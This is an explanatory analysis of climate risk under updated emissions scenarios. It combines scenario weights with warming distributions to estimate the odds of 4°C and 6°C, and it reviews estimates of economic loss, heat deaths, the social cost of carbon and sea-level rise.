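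The scenario paper largely supports him on the status of the extensions. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe them as "decoupled from the outcomes of IAM simulations", meaning that no integrated assessment model produced them. They explain that uncertainty about society grows so large after 2100 that such models lose much of their value. They judged the extensions' plausibility only against physical limits, such as how much fossil fuel exists, and call this assessment less comprehensive than the one for this century.

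The software that produces the extensions is also simple by design. A user sets a few properties, such as the date of net-zero emissions and the amount of carbon removal, and the program draws a path that fits them (Mittal, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FLEX*). In High, emissions stay slightly above their 2100 level until 2180 and reach zero by 2250. In Medium, they fall to zero during the twenty-second century.

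"Conventional modeling of today's policies" is therefore a poor description of the 2150 figures, because after 2100 the Medium path follows a rule its designers chose rather than current policies. That rule is hardly alarmist, since it assumes emissions will fall. By Pielke's own figure, Medium emits about 1,300 billion tonnes between 2100 and 2150, an average of 26 billion a year, compared with 34 billion in 2100. If emissions stayed at their 2100 level, the chance of 4°C by 2150 would be higher than 25%.

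Van Vuuren and colleagues write that the extension of the High scenario simulates "the highest plausible emissions levels", although they add that it may need more fossil fuel than proven and probable reserves contain. They also want every climate model to continue its scenario to 2150. Pielke therefore goes too far when he writes that nobody created the extensions to represent plausible futures.

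His comparison with RCP8.5 is correct, but it doesn't show that the later warming is impossible. The main objection to RCP8.5 was that coal use had to grow too fast. Coal use grows far more slowly in High, which reaches the same total emissions by emitting for about 50 more years. The objection about fuel supply still applies, because High emits about 6,600 billion tonnes by 2150, more than twice the 2,866 billion that Van Vuuren and colleagues give for proven reserves.

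The ten-million-member ensemble is a separate check, because its emissions after 2100 come from expert judgment and not from the extensions. In the ensemble, the chance of exceeding 8.5 W/m² by 2150 is 6.9%. This supports Wallace-Wells and Hausfather's claim that the warming once associated with RCP8.5 remains possible, though the chance is far below the 60–70% chance of 4°C under High.

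## Combining the odds of emissions with climate uncertainty

Hausfather's odds of 4°C and 5°C of warming all assume that the world follows one particular scenario. Calculating the unconditional probability of each level of warming requires combining the odds of each emissions path with the odds of each possible climate response to it.

### The formula

The overall chance of passing a temperature is a weighted average. Each scenario gets a weight, which is the probability that emissions end up on that path or close to it. The weights must add up to 100%. Multiply each weight by the chance of passing the temperature in that scenario, then add the results:

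P(warming above T) = sum over all scenarios of [weight × P(warming above T in that scenario)]

Hausfather's FaIR runs give a median and a 95th percentile for each scenario in 2100, but he counted the runs above 4°C in 2100 only for Medium. A lognormal curve can fill the gaps. It is a lopsided bell curve that never goes below zero and stretches further above the median than below it. The calculation for High, with a median of 3.3°C and a 95th percentile of 4.4°C, has three steps:

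- The spread is ln(4.4 ÷ 3.3) ÷ 1.645 = 0.175. (In a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle.)
- The distance from the median to 4°C is ln(4 ÷ 3.3) ÷ 0.175 = 1.10 standard deviations.
- About 14% of a bell curve is more than 1.10 standard deviations above the middle, so the chance of passing 4°C is 14%.

The same steps give the other figures in the table.

| Scenario | Median in 2100 | 95th percentile | Chance above 4°C | Chance above 6°C |
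|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.6°C | 6.2°C | 78% | 7% |
| High | 3.3°C | 4.4°C | 14% | 0.03% |
| Medium | 2.9°C | 3.9°C | 4% | 0.003% |
| Low | 1.8°C | 2.7°C | 0.06% | under 0.001% |

For the Medium scenario, the curve gives 3.7% and Hausfather's direct count gives about 3%. Rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the difference, since a 95th percentile of 3.85°C instead of 3.9°C would give 3.1%.

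### Two sets of weights

The weights below are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works. Nobody has measured them.

Suppose someone gives SSP5-8.5 a 50% chance, Medium 40% and Low 10%. This is roughly the view that RCP8.5 is business as usual and that governments are about as likely as not to change course. The chance of passing 4°C by 2100 is then 50% × 78% + 40% × 4% + 10% × 0.06%, or about 40%. The chance of passing 6°C is about 3.6%.

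Weights of 1% for SSP5-8.5, 10% for High, 60% for Medium and 29% for Low fit the recent evidence on emissions much better. With these weights, the chance of passing 4°C falls to 4.4% and the chance of passing 6°C falls to 0.08%. The change comes entirely from the weights, because the climate uncertainty is the same as before.

| Scenario | Weight | Percentage points added to the chance of 4°C | Percentage points added to the chance of 6°C |
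|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 1% | 0.78 | 0.072 |
| High | 10% | 1.36 | 0.003 |
| Medium | 60% | 2.23 | 0.002 |
| Low | 29% | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
| Total | 100% | 4.4 | 0.08 |

SSP5-8.5 has a weight of only 1%, yet it accounts for under a fifth of the 4°C risk and over nine-tenths of the 6°C risk. Its share is so much larger at 6°C because the probability of warming under each scenario falls quickly with distance from the median, and 6°C is about 1.5 standard deviations above the median of SSP5-8.5 but four above the median of Medium. Warming can reach 4°C under moderate emissions if the climate is unusually sensitive, but reaching 6°C by 2100 requires both an unusually sensitive climate and very high emissions.

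The exact probability of SSP5-8.5 therefore matters much more for the chance of 6°C than for the chance of 4°C. Raising its weight from 1% to 5%, taking the difference from Medium, lifts the chance of 4°C from 4.4% to about 7% and the chance of 6°C from 0.08% to about 0.36%. A 1% chance of 6°C by 2100 would require SSP5-8.5 to have a probability of about 14%.

### Results with published weights and random emissions paths

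Venmans and Carr wanted a single temperature distribution for dyke builders, investors and insurers, and they built it from the weights they had chosen for the older scenarios. Combining these weights with the IPCC's warming ranges for 2081–2100, and fitting lognormal curves as before, gives a 2–3% chance of passing 4°C and about a 0.03% chance of passing 6°C. Both chances are lower than in the 1% example, partly because the 2081–2100 average is cooler than 2100 itself.

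Other researchers draw a large number of emissions paths at random instead of choosing scenarios by hand. Sarofim and colleagues did this with the RFF projections. A lognormal curve through their median warming for 2100 (2.8°C) and their 95th percentile (4.2°C) gives about a 7% chance of passing 4°C and a 0.1% chance of passing 6°C. The 4°C figure is fairly secure because 4°C is close to the published 95th percentile. The 6°C figure is probably too high, because the lower end of their range suggests a distribution less skewed than a lognormal.

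*Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) used 1,000 paths of CO2 emissions from 2025 to 2100, built from projections of population, income and carbon intensity. It combined the results of different climate models into one forecast, then held emissions at their median path to see how much uncertainty remained. Climate parameters, mainly climate sensitivity, contributed 43% of the variance in projected warming, more than any other source.

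### Where the calculation could go wrong

The fitted curve may make the tail too thin. For three of the four scenarios, it puts the 5th percentile about 0.1°C lower than the FaIR runs do, which suggests that the real results are more lopsided than a lognormal and have a longer hot tail. This hardly affects SSP5-8.5, because 6°C is inside its published range, but it could matter a lot for Medium. If one of Hausfather's 841 runs passed 6°C under Medium, the chance would be 0.12% instead of 0.003%. The total in the 1% example would nearly double, to 0.15%, and SSP5-8.5 would supply only about half of it. The claim that very high emissions account for nearly all of the 6°C risk therefore depends on the tail of the curve, which nobody can check well.

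The scenarios are also only a sample of possible futures, and their weights have to cover everything in between, including the large gap between High (3.3°C) and SSP5-8.5 (4.6°C). Moving three percentage points of weight from Medium to SSP3-7.0 (3.7°C) would raise the chance of 4°C by about one percentage point and the chance of 6°C by only about 0.01 percentage points, assuming the range for SSP3-7.0 is about as wide as the others. Venmans and Carr raise the deeper problem that nobody knows the full list of possible outcomes, because there may be political changes, inventions or tipping points that no one has imagined. They offer their distribution as an informed best guess for others to update.

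The formula also assumes that emissions don't depend on how the climate responds. But if the planet warmed unusually fast, people might cut emissions sooner, remove more CO2 or try to cool it by reflecting sunlight. If this kept half of the High and Medium worlds that were heading for 4°C from reaching it, the total in the 1% example would fall from 4.4% to 2.6%. Governments have responded slowly to the warming so far, though. Such a response probably lowers the odds of extreme warming, but it is very hard to say by how much.

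Looking only as far as 2100 understates the risk. Hausfather's odds of passing 4°C by 2150 are 25% under Medium and 60% under High. Weighting them as in the 1% example gives about a 22% chance, five times the figure for 2100, if emissions follow the scenarios' extensions. A rough extension of his figures suggests around a 1% chance of reaching 6°C by 2150. The weights are little more than guesses that far out, because policy could easily change course over a century.

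### The 11% estimate

The most famous estimate of the chance of extreme warming is much higher than any of these. In *Climate Shock*, the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman (2015) put the chance of more than 6°C at about 11%, which people often quote as the chance under current policies. The calculations above estimate a different probability.

Wagner and Weitzman started from an IEA scenario in which governments kept their existing commitments and greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 700 parts per million of CO2 by 2100. They asked how much the planet would eventually warm if the concentration stayed at that level. The pre-industrial level was 280, so 700 is 2.5 times as high, or 1.32 doublings. Warming would therefore be 1.32 times the climate sensitivity, and would pass 6°C if the sensitivity were above about 4.5°C.

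The 11% thus comes almost directly from the odds they gave to a sensitivity above 4.5°C. In 2013 the IPCC had called 1.5–4.5°C the "likely" range, meaning a probability of at least 66%. Wagner and Weitzman reasoned that the IPCC would have written "very likely" if it had meant more than 90%. They chose the midpoint, 78%, and divided the remaining 22% equally above and below the range, which left 11% above 4.5°C. The exact result for 700 parts per million was 10.6%. When they put 70% in the likely range instead, it rose to 14.6%.

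They were most worried by how fast the odds of extreme warming grow. In their table, as concentrations increase from 500 to 800 parts per million, median warming rises from 2.2°C to 3.9°C, while the chance of more than 6°C rises from 1.2% to 17.3%. In a later article, *New Climate-Economic Thinking*, they wrote that this warming would happen "over decades and centuries."

Newer estimates of climate sensitivity have barely changed the 11%, even though the IPCC's upper limit has come down. A lognormal curve through the IPCC's 2021 figures (a best estimate of 3°C and a 95th percentile of 5°C) gives about a 10% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C. Its upper tail is thinner than that of Wagner and Weitzman's curve, but its middle is higher, at 3°C instead of 2.6°C, and the two differences nearly cancel out at 4.5°C.

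Their concentration also still looks reasonable, since Sarofim and colleagues found a median forcing in 2100 of 5.1 W/m², equivalent to roughly 700 parts per million. Most of the gap between 11% and the 0.1% or less for 2100 therefore exists because the 11% is for eventual warming. A very sensitive climate takes especially long to warm fully, so the hottest cases are the furthest from their full warming in 2100.

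Whether the world reaches that eventual warming depends on future emissions. The concentration stays constant only if small, steady emissions continue for centuries, replacing the CO2 that the oceans absorb. If people stop emitting, the concentration falls and the temperature stays roughly level for about a century, so the 11% is too high for a world that reaches net zero soon after 2100. It could be too low for a world that keeps emitting heavily, because the concentration would rise past 700 ppm.

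Wagner's recent work focuses on this century. *Probable Climates* (Kim, Behrndt and colleagues, 2026), a set of charts he co-wrote, ranks SSP2-4.5 and a similar scenario from the oil company Shell as the most probable, with about 2.8°C of warming by 2100.

There is a similar problem of interpretation with an older estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell (2013), which inferred from the IPCC's 2007 report a roughly 10% chance that warming would exceed 6.4°C by 2100. That chance applied only to a high-emissions scenario. Multiplying it by even a 5% chance of such emissions would give 0.5%.

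### Halstead's estimates

John Halstead, who writes about climate change and long-term risks, has published both a fairly high and a very low estimate of the chance of extreme warming. His first model used probability ranges for population, income and CO2 per dollar to calculate a range of emissions for a world that makes no extra effort on climate. With the climate sensitivity he considered most plausible, the chance of eventual warming above 6°C was 6% if emissions stopped in 2100 and 16% if they continued to 2200. With Wagner and Weitzman's sensitivity, the chances were 15% and 24%.

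The original version gave a lower risk because Halstead had mistakenly used CO2 per dollar instead of CO2 per unit of energy as the last factor of the Kaya identity. CO2 per dollar already includes improvements in energy efficiency, so the model appears to have counted them twice, which made its emissions estimates too low. Johannes Ackva, a climate researcher at the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, pointed out the error, and Halstead switched to a simpler version of the identity.

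Ackva thought the corrected emissions were too high. Halstead had extrapolated carbon intensity from a thirty-year trend that included China's coal boom. He had also treated the factors as independent, so in his simulations a very rich world was as likely as a poor one to keep burning dirty fuel. Emissions exceeded RCP8.5 in more than 5% of his simulated futures, which is hard to reconcile with the later evidence on coal and solar power.

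His estimate of climate sensitivity turned out to be too low. He argued that many studies had long upper tails because they began by treating all sensitivities up to 10°C or 20°C as equally likely, even though Charney's committee had settled on a much narrower range in 1979, before most of the modern data existed. This was a fair criticism of those studies, but his preferred range was 1.2–3.6°C. The IPCC's 2021 range of 2–5°C is much closer to Wagner and Weitzman's curve, whose 95th percentile is about 5.4°C.

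Soon after the 2021 IPCC report, Halstead and Ackva (2021), in *Good news on climate change*, put the chance of more than 6°C of warming at "well below 1%", assuming that governments keep their current policies and that emissions stop in 2100. Studies at the time suggested that emissions would most likely be near RCP4.5, with a range from RCP2.6 to RCP6, and even for RCP6 the IPCC's 95th percentile was about 4°C. They mainly emphasised that the estimated risk had fallen, and said they disagreed with each other "a fair amount" about its absolute level.

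They attributed the fall from 11% to lower emissions and a lower probability of very high climate sensitivity. Both contributed, but much of the fall is due to estimating the warming caused by a given amount of emissions instead of the eventual warming at a fixed concentration. The change was reasonable, since concentrations are unlikely to stay fixed, but it means that comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the danger has declined.

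Their conclusion holds up even though, as they acknowledged, they looked only at the most likely emissions. A 1% chance of SSP5-8.5 adds only about 0.07 percentage points to the chance of 6°C of warming by 2100.

*Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2022) gives similar figures for current policy, with about a 5% chance of 4°C of warming and well below 1% for 6°C. Given likely trends in policy, Halstead estimates a less than 1% chance of warming above 4.4°C. The weights in the 1% example give 1.7%, so his estimate requires more confidence that policy will keep getting stronger.

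In Halstead's worst case, people burn all recoverable fossil fuels, emitting up to about 11,000 billion tonnes of CO2. The most likely warming is 7°C, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5°C. Halstead finds this scenario almost impossible to believe, because coal mining would have to improve dramatically while clean energy, which gets far more money and attention, stopped improving.

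## Estimates of economic loss and deaths

Researchers estimate the economic loss in a scenario with a damage function, which gives the expected loss at each level of warming. Many of the best-known estimates used RCP8.5, which now looks very unlikely. But economists disagree widely about the loss at any given temperature, and some of the highest estimates don't depend on an extreme scenario.

### From warming to losses

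Economists usually express the loss as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. They compare the economy of 2100 with what it would be in a cooler world, not with today's economy. If incomes would otherwise grow to six times their current level by 2100 and warming reduces them by 20%, people will still be almost five times as rich as they are now.

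Researchers build damage functions in two main ways. In the bottom-up approach, they estimate the harm to farming, health, energy use and other sectors separately and add it up. In the top-down approach, they study how GDP changed in hotter and cooler years and assume that future warming will have similar effects. Bottom-up functions make the causes of the harm explicit, as Pielke (2026) points out in *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics*, but they leave out any harm that researchers haven't thought of or can't measure.

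Top-down results depend heavily on how long the harm from warming lasts. Warming can lower output by a fixed percentage (a "level effect") or slow its growth, so that the loss builds up every year (a "growth effect"). In a hypothetical example, a level effect of 0.5% still lowers income by 0.5% after 75 years, while growth that is 0.5 percentage points slower lowers it by about 31%.

A scenario's assumptions about population, income and people's ability to adapt also affect the estimates. The same warming does more harm to people who can't afford air conditioning. Some studies make their own assumptions about local warming. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) applied the same climate assumptions to several American studies and found that one had assumed much more US warming than published projections show.

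### Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's 23%

Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) produced the best-known top-down estimate in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, using data on 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. Because hot and cold countries differ in many ways besides temperature, they compared each country with itself in warmer and cooler years, after removing worldwide shocks and the country's own growth trend.

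Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) found that economies do best at an average annual temperature of about 13°C and do increasingly badly above it. Rich and poor countries responded similarly, and the response was nearly the same before and after 1990, so they saw little sign that people had adapted.

They then applied this relationship to RCP8.5, which they called "business as usual", and to the rapid economic growth of SSP5. They projected that world output in 2100 would be 23% lower than without climate change. The range was wide, with a 29% chance that warming would raise output. Average income would be 75% lower in the poorest 40% of countries and slightly higher in the richest 20%, because most of the richest countries are cool.

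Under RCP8.5, 5% of countries are poorer in 2100 than today if economic growth follows SSP5, but 43% are if it follows the slower path of SSP3. Combining RCP8.5 with SSP3 is somewhat artificial, because SSP3 never reached 8.5 W/m² in the models.

### Larger losses from global temperature

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), Bilal and Känzig estimated far greater losses without assuming extreme warming. They used global temperature instead of each country's own, because droughts, storms and heavy rain depend partly on distant oceans. Studies like the one by Burke and colleagues filter out anything that affects every country in the same year, including changes in global temperature.

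Bilal and Känzig tracked GDP after years when the world was unexpectedly warm. In data on 173 countries since 1960, a 1°C shock reduced world GDP per person by up to 14%, with the largest effect after six years. Those shocks fade, so they calculated the effect of permanent warming separately and got a loss of 22% per degree. A second dataset, covering 43 countries since 1860, gave a loss of 34% per degree.

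In the main projection, the planet warms by 3°C by 2100, about the same as in the Medium scenario. GDP per person is 53% lower than it would have been if warming had stopped in 2024, with a 95% range of 29–77%. The same method applied to each country's own temperature gives a loss of only about 3% for a permanent 1°C of warming, which is not statistically significant.

Other researchers have found that including weather elsewhere in the world raises the estimated economic loss. An Australian study that accounted for damage spreading through supply chains projected that average income would fall by 16% at 2°C of warming and 40% at 4°C, according to The Daily Climate's *Global economic losses from climate change may be far worse than predicted*.

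The main weakness of Bilal and Känzig's method is that natural swings in global temperature are small, so estimating the loss per degree means scaling up a weak signal. El Niño, for example, warms the planet slightly but also disrupts rainfall in its own way, and the method attributes all the harm to temperature. Bilal and Känzig report similar results without El Niño, but the economist Finbar Curtin reran their analysis and found that the results from the post-1960 data, which they used for their projections, do depend on El Niño.

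*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* also implies that the world would already be more than 20% richer if it hadn't warmed since 1960. According to the paper, such a gradual loss is hard to see among ordinary economic fluctuations. That may be true, but it also makes the claim very difficult to check. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at 12% per degree of warming.

### The retracted Potsdam study

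*The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz), published in *Nature* in April 2024, soon became one of the most influential top-down estimates. Using 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions, the researchers, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19% loss of income within 26 years, regardless of future emissions. Newspapers reported this as $38 trillion a year by 2049. The study projected a 62% loss by 2100 under high emissions.

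In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the study. One found anomalies in the economic data for Uzbekistan, but only for 1995–1999. Without that country, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, as Woodward and Ballard (2025) report in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*.

The other critique came from Christof Schötz, a statistician who also works at the Potsdam Institute. His paper, *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change* (Schötz 2025), argued that the study had underestimated its uncertainty. Regions in the same country or trading area tend to boom and slump together, so 1,600 regions provide much less evidence than 1,600 independent ones would. He found that the results were no longer statistically significant after he corrected for this.

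Kotz and his co-authors revised the data and the method, which changed the estimated mid-century loss from 19% to 17% and widened the range around it. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and Kotz's team retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They plan to submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignores links between distant regions in the same economic zone. Kotz's team replied that the correlations weaken with distance.

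By then the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had built the study into its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

The 62% estimate for 2100 had two problems, its reliance on the Uzbek data and, as Pielke (2025) noted in *Too Big to Fail*, its use of RCP8.5. Assuming lower emissions would change the mid-century estimate much less, because the scenarios have not diverged far by 2050. The corrected estimate of 23% for 2100 matches that of Burke and colleagues, but this is weak confirmation because both used RCP8.5 and similar methods.

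### Can past data settle the question?

In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess (2026) argue that historical GDP data can't provide a reliable estimate of climate damage. The effect of heat differs between countries and changes as they grow richer. For example, El Salvador and Iraq have about the same average temperature, but El Salvador's economy did better in hotter years and Iraq's did worse. There isn't enough data to estimate a separate relationship between heat and GDP for every place and time, so researchers fit one relationship to the whole world.

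A few extreme events can distort the estimate for every country. Rwanda's genocide happened in a hot year and Armenia's economic collapse in a cold one. When Curtin and Burgess removed six such observations from the more than 6,000 used by Burke and colleagues, the estimated effect of temperature shrank by about a quarter.

Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026), in *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels*, tested whether climate data could predict GDP in years they had left out when fitting their models. They chose from more than 700 climate variables. Average temperature had no predictive power, and the best variable, the previous year's peak humidity, had little. They also found errors in the economic data. One database showed Madrid's output falling by almost 90% between 1994 and 1995, and a later version changed this to a 5% rise.

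Curtin and Burgess say explicitly that these results don't show that warming is harmless. The effect of a slightly hot year is small compared with that of a war or a recession, so it could easily go undetected. Pielke goes further and argues that there is no single relationship between average temperature and GDP. On either view, the low top-down estimates are as unreliable as the high ones.

### Combining the studies

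Meta-analyses combine many estimates, which reduces the influence of any one study. *Methodology Matters* (Howard and Sterner, 2025) estimates a loss of 3.2–9.2% of GDP at 3°C of warming, depending on whether growth effects are included. Adding catastrophic impacts raises this to 12.5–18.5%. The paper's best estimate, which weights these possibilities by probability, is 7.1–12.6%. Howard (2026) reports that the update used 105 estimates from 38 studies, up from 26 from 20 studies.

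The modelling study *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses another updated meta-analysis, based on 69 estimates, and reports that it implies a loss of only about 2.1% at 3°C. Howard and Sterner attribute a similar gap between their results and those of the economists Barrage and Nordhaus mainly to which studies each team included and how it weighted them.

*The Effects of Climate Change on GDP in the 21st Century* (Shirley and Swanson, 2025), a working paper from the US Congressional Budget Office, combines a range of damage estimates with a range of temperatures, using emissions scenarios that broadly reflect current policies. It projects that US GDP in 2100 will be, on average, 4% lower than if temperatures stayed at their 2024 level. There is a 5% chance that it will be at least 21% lower and a similar chance that it will be at least 6% higher. These estimates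 already account for the probability of each temperature, so readers don't need to multiply them by the probability of a scenario.

### One damage function, three scenarios

Howard and Sterner's estimate can show how much of a headline figure comes from the scenario. Their original 2017 function was quadratic, as *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) explains, so the loss grows with the square of the warming. Assuming the same shape, and taking the lower of their two best estimates (7.1% at 3°C), the formula is:

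loss = 7.1% × (warming ÷ 3)²

The table applies it to the central warming in three scenarios. For comparison, the last column uses a straight line from zero to a 23% loss at 4.6°C, because Burke and colleagues found that losses rise roughly in proportion to warming.

| Scenario | Warming in 2100 | Loss, quadratic function | Loss, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.6°C | 16.7% | 23% |
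| High | 3.3°C | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| Medium | 2.9°C | 6.6% | 14.5% |

With the quadratic function, the loss under SSP5-8.5 is 2.5 times the loss under Medium, so about 60% of the SSP5-8.5 figure comes from choosing that scenario over Medium. This share is the same whether the loss at 3°C is 2% or 12%. With the linear function, the share is 37%, or just over half if the line starts from today's temperature instead of the pre-industrial one.

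The choice of function matters even more. For warming of about 3°C, the estimates above run from 2.1% to 53%, a 25-fold range. Replacing RCP8.5 with a realistic scenario corrects a known bias in older figures, but most of this uncertainty remains.

Losses also depend on how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Under the Medium scenario, there is a 5% chance that warming exceeds 3.9°C, and the quadratic function gives a loss of 12% at 3.9°C.

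SSP5-8.5 contributes little to the average loss if its probability is low. With the illustrative weights used earlier for the odds of extreme warming (1% for SSP5-8.5, 10% for High, 60% for Medium and 29% for Low), the average loss is about 5.7%. SSP5-8.5 accounts for less than 0.2 percentage points of that, but for over 90% of the chance of 6°C of warming.

### Deaths from heat and cold

Both heat and cold kill people, so warming raises deaths in some places and lowers them in others. In *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2020) collected death records from 40 countries with 38% of the world's population. They measured how death rates change on very hot and very cold days, and how income and a warm local climate reduce the effect. They then projected deaths for more than 24,000 regions, most of which have no such records.

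One study estimates that under RCP8.5, climate change would add 73 deaths a year per 100,000 people by the end of the century, about as many as all cancers cause now. In a world of 10 billion people, that would be roughly 7 million deaths a year. The middle half of the study's results runs from 6 to 101 deaths per 100,000. Without income growth and adaptation, the estimate would be about three times as high.

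The effect on death rates varies widely by place, from a 17% rise in Accra, Ghana, to a 15% fall in Berlin, where winters become milder. Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* estimates that, under RCP8.5 and the slow growth of SSP3, deaths rise by 106.7 per 100,000 in low-income countries and fall by 25.2 per 100,000 in high-income ones.

Under lower emissions the changes are much smaller. Hannah Ritchie's *How many people die from extreme temperatures, and how this could change* (Our World in Data, 2024) used projections based on the same method for RCP4.5, which she considered much closer to the current path. In India, the death rate rises by about 6 per 100,000 by 2050. That is around 100,000 extra deaths a year, compared with the 14.6 million people expected to die there each year by then. The rate rises by 20 per 100,000 in Bangladesh and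 falls in Britain, Sweden and Canada.

Those figures are for 2050, so they can't be compared directly with the end-of-century RCP8.5 figures. *Estimating future heat-related and cold-related mortality under climate change*, a study of 854 European cities, allows a fairer comparison. It projects that, without adaptation, warming would add 8–10 net deaths per 100,000 people a year late in the century under SSP2-4.5 and 45 under SSP3-7.0, with a range of 0.7 to 106 for SSP3-7.0. About one degree of extra warming therefore raises net deaths roughly five-fold. The net figure is added heat deaths minus avoided cold deaths, so a moderate rise in heat deaths can change it a great deal.

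Projected deaths depend on the scenario in the same way. Daniel Bressler projected 83 million excess deaths by 2100 (State of the Planet, 2021). His baseline reached 4.1°C of warming in 2100, above the 95th percentile for the Medium scenario. He also estimated that every million tonnes of CO2 emitted in 2020 would kill 226 people. That number would also be lower with a cooler baseline.

### Reporting losses by warming level

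Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reporting impacts for each level of warming instead of each scenario, using the years in a model run around the time it reaches that level. They can then apply a result for 3°C to any scenario that gets that warm, even if the original run used RCP8.5, so a large body of existing research remains useful.

The method works less well for losses that depend on how fast the planet warms. At the rates in Hausfather's runs, SSP5-8.5 passes 3°C around 2060, more than 20 years before High and about 50 years before Medium. People in the slower scenarios have more time to change crops, move or install cooling, so a result from RCP8.5 may overstate their losses. Two scenarios at 3°C can also differ in sea level and, because of air pollution, in rainfall and harvests.

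A world that reaches 3°C in 2060 under SSP5 would also have a different population, age structure and income from one that reaches it in 2110 under Medium. The contrast between rich and poor countries in the mortality projections suggests that these differences could matter as much as the temperature. Losses also depend on whether people and goods can move. OECD's *Measuring the macroeconomic cost of climate change from the ground up* (2026) found that migration and trade spread losses more evenly between regions, though housing costs rise where people arrive and wages may fall where they leave. Trade barriers like those in High would reduce this protection.

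Estimates of the harm at a given temperature have also risen over time. The IPCC's Working Group II, which covers impacts, assesses risk in five categories called "reasons for concern", including extreme weather and harm to threatened ecosystems. In 2022 it judged the risk in all five to be higher at a given level of warming than earlier reports had. In their Skeptical Science article, Hausfather, Peters and Forster cite this as one reason the end of RCP8.5 doesn't rule out the worst projected impacts.

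Expected harm has fallen by less than expected warming. But the IPCC's judgement is about categories of risk, not percentages of GDP, so it can't be used to calculate how much of the benefit of lower expected warming has been lost.

### The social cost of carbon

Governments use the social cost of carbon to decide whether a climate policy is worth its price. The emissions scenario affects this figure because an extra tonne of CO2 usually does more harm in a hotter world. With the quadratic function above, a further degree of warming would cost about 8.0% of GDP at 4.6°C and 5.4% at 2.9°C. With a linear function, it would cost the same at both temperatures.

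Carleton and colleagues estimated that one tonne of CO2 causes $36.60 of harm through deaths alone under the high scenario, RCP8.5, and $17.10 under RCP4.5, less than half as much. The uncertainty is larger than this difference, with the middle half of the RCP4.5 results running from −$24.70 (a net benefit) to $53.60.

Bilal and Känzig estimate a social cost of carbon of more than $1,200 a tonne for a world that reaches 3°C, and at least $370 for any discount rate and warming path they consider plausible. (The discount rate determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one.) When they use local temperatures, the estimate is $149. Their choice of temperature measure changes the social cost of carbon far more than switching from RCP8.5 to RCP4.5 does in the mortality study.

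Lower emissions projections also haven't lowered the kind of social cost of carbon estimate that governments use. Rennert and colleagues, whose median emissions projection is slightly below SSP2-4.5, estimated $185 a tonne, more than three times the Biden administration's interim value of about $51. They used a lower discount rate and newer damage estimates, which together outweighed any reduction from using more realistic emissions.

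## Sea level, ocean circulation and extreme heat

Damage functions express the harm from warming as a percentage of GDP, without showing how the harm comes about or how long it takes. Sea level, ocean currents and heatwaves respond to warming at very different speeds, so dropping SSP5-8.5 changes the outlook for each by a different amount.

### Sea level in 2100

The sea rises because water expands as it warms and because glaciers and ice sheets lose ice. Both processes are slow, so the choice of emissions path makes little difference for several decades. According to the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021), the central projection for 2050 is 18 cm above the 1995–2014 average under SSP1-1.9, the scenario with the fastest cuts, and 23 cm under SSP5-8.5. The gap between the projections is wider by 2100.

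| Scenario | Central projection for 2100 | "Likely" range |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1-2.6 | 0.44 m | 0.32–0.62 m |
| SSP2-4.5 | 0.56 m | 0.44–0.76 m |
| SSP3-7.0 | 0.68 m | 0.55–0.90 m |
| SSP5-8.5 | 0.77 m | 0.63–1.01 m |

On this scale, the Medium scenario of 2026 would bring about 0.6 m of sea-level rise, and High slightly more. Projected warming is more than a third lower under Medium than under SSP5-8.5, but sea-level rise is only about a fifth lower.

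The most alarming figure, almost 2 m by 2100, depends much more on SSP5-8.5. The IPCC published it as a low-likelihood case that it could not rule out. The curve shows the 83rd percentile of SSP5-8.5 projections that include poorly understood ice-sheet processes (IPCC, 2024). It reaches about 1.6 m above the 1995–2014 level, or nearly 1.8 m above the 1900 level. Under SSP1-2.6, the 83rd percentile with the same processes included reaches only about 0.8 m.

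If that distribution is right and SSP5-8.5 has a 1% chance, there is about a 0.17% chance (17% of 1%) that the world follows SSP5-8.5 and the sea rises by more than 1.6 m this century. Other scenarios add to the chance of such a rise. But the IPCC has low confidence in the distribution, mainly because of one disputed mechanism.

### Collapsing ice cliffs

Floating ice shelves hold back many of Antarctica's glaciers. If warm water and air destroyed a shelf, the glacier behind it could be left with a cliff so tall that the ice collapsed under its own weight. In parts of West Antarctica the bedrock slopes downwards inland, so each collapse might expose a taller cliff and lead to further collapse. Glaciologists call this marine ice cliff instability.

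In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard added the mechanism to an ice-sheet model and found that Antarctica alone could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100 under RCP8.5. After refining the model, DeConto and a larger team lowered the central estimate to about 34 cm in 2021. At 3°C of warming, they projected about 15 cm by 2100, with ice loss accelerating suddenly from around 2060. By 2300, they projected roughly 1.5 m from Antarctica at 3°C and nearly 10 m under RCP8.5.

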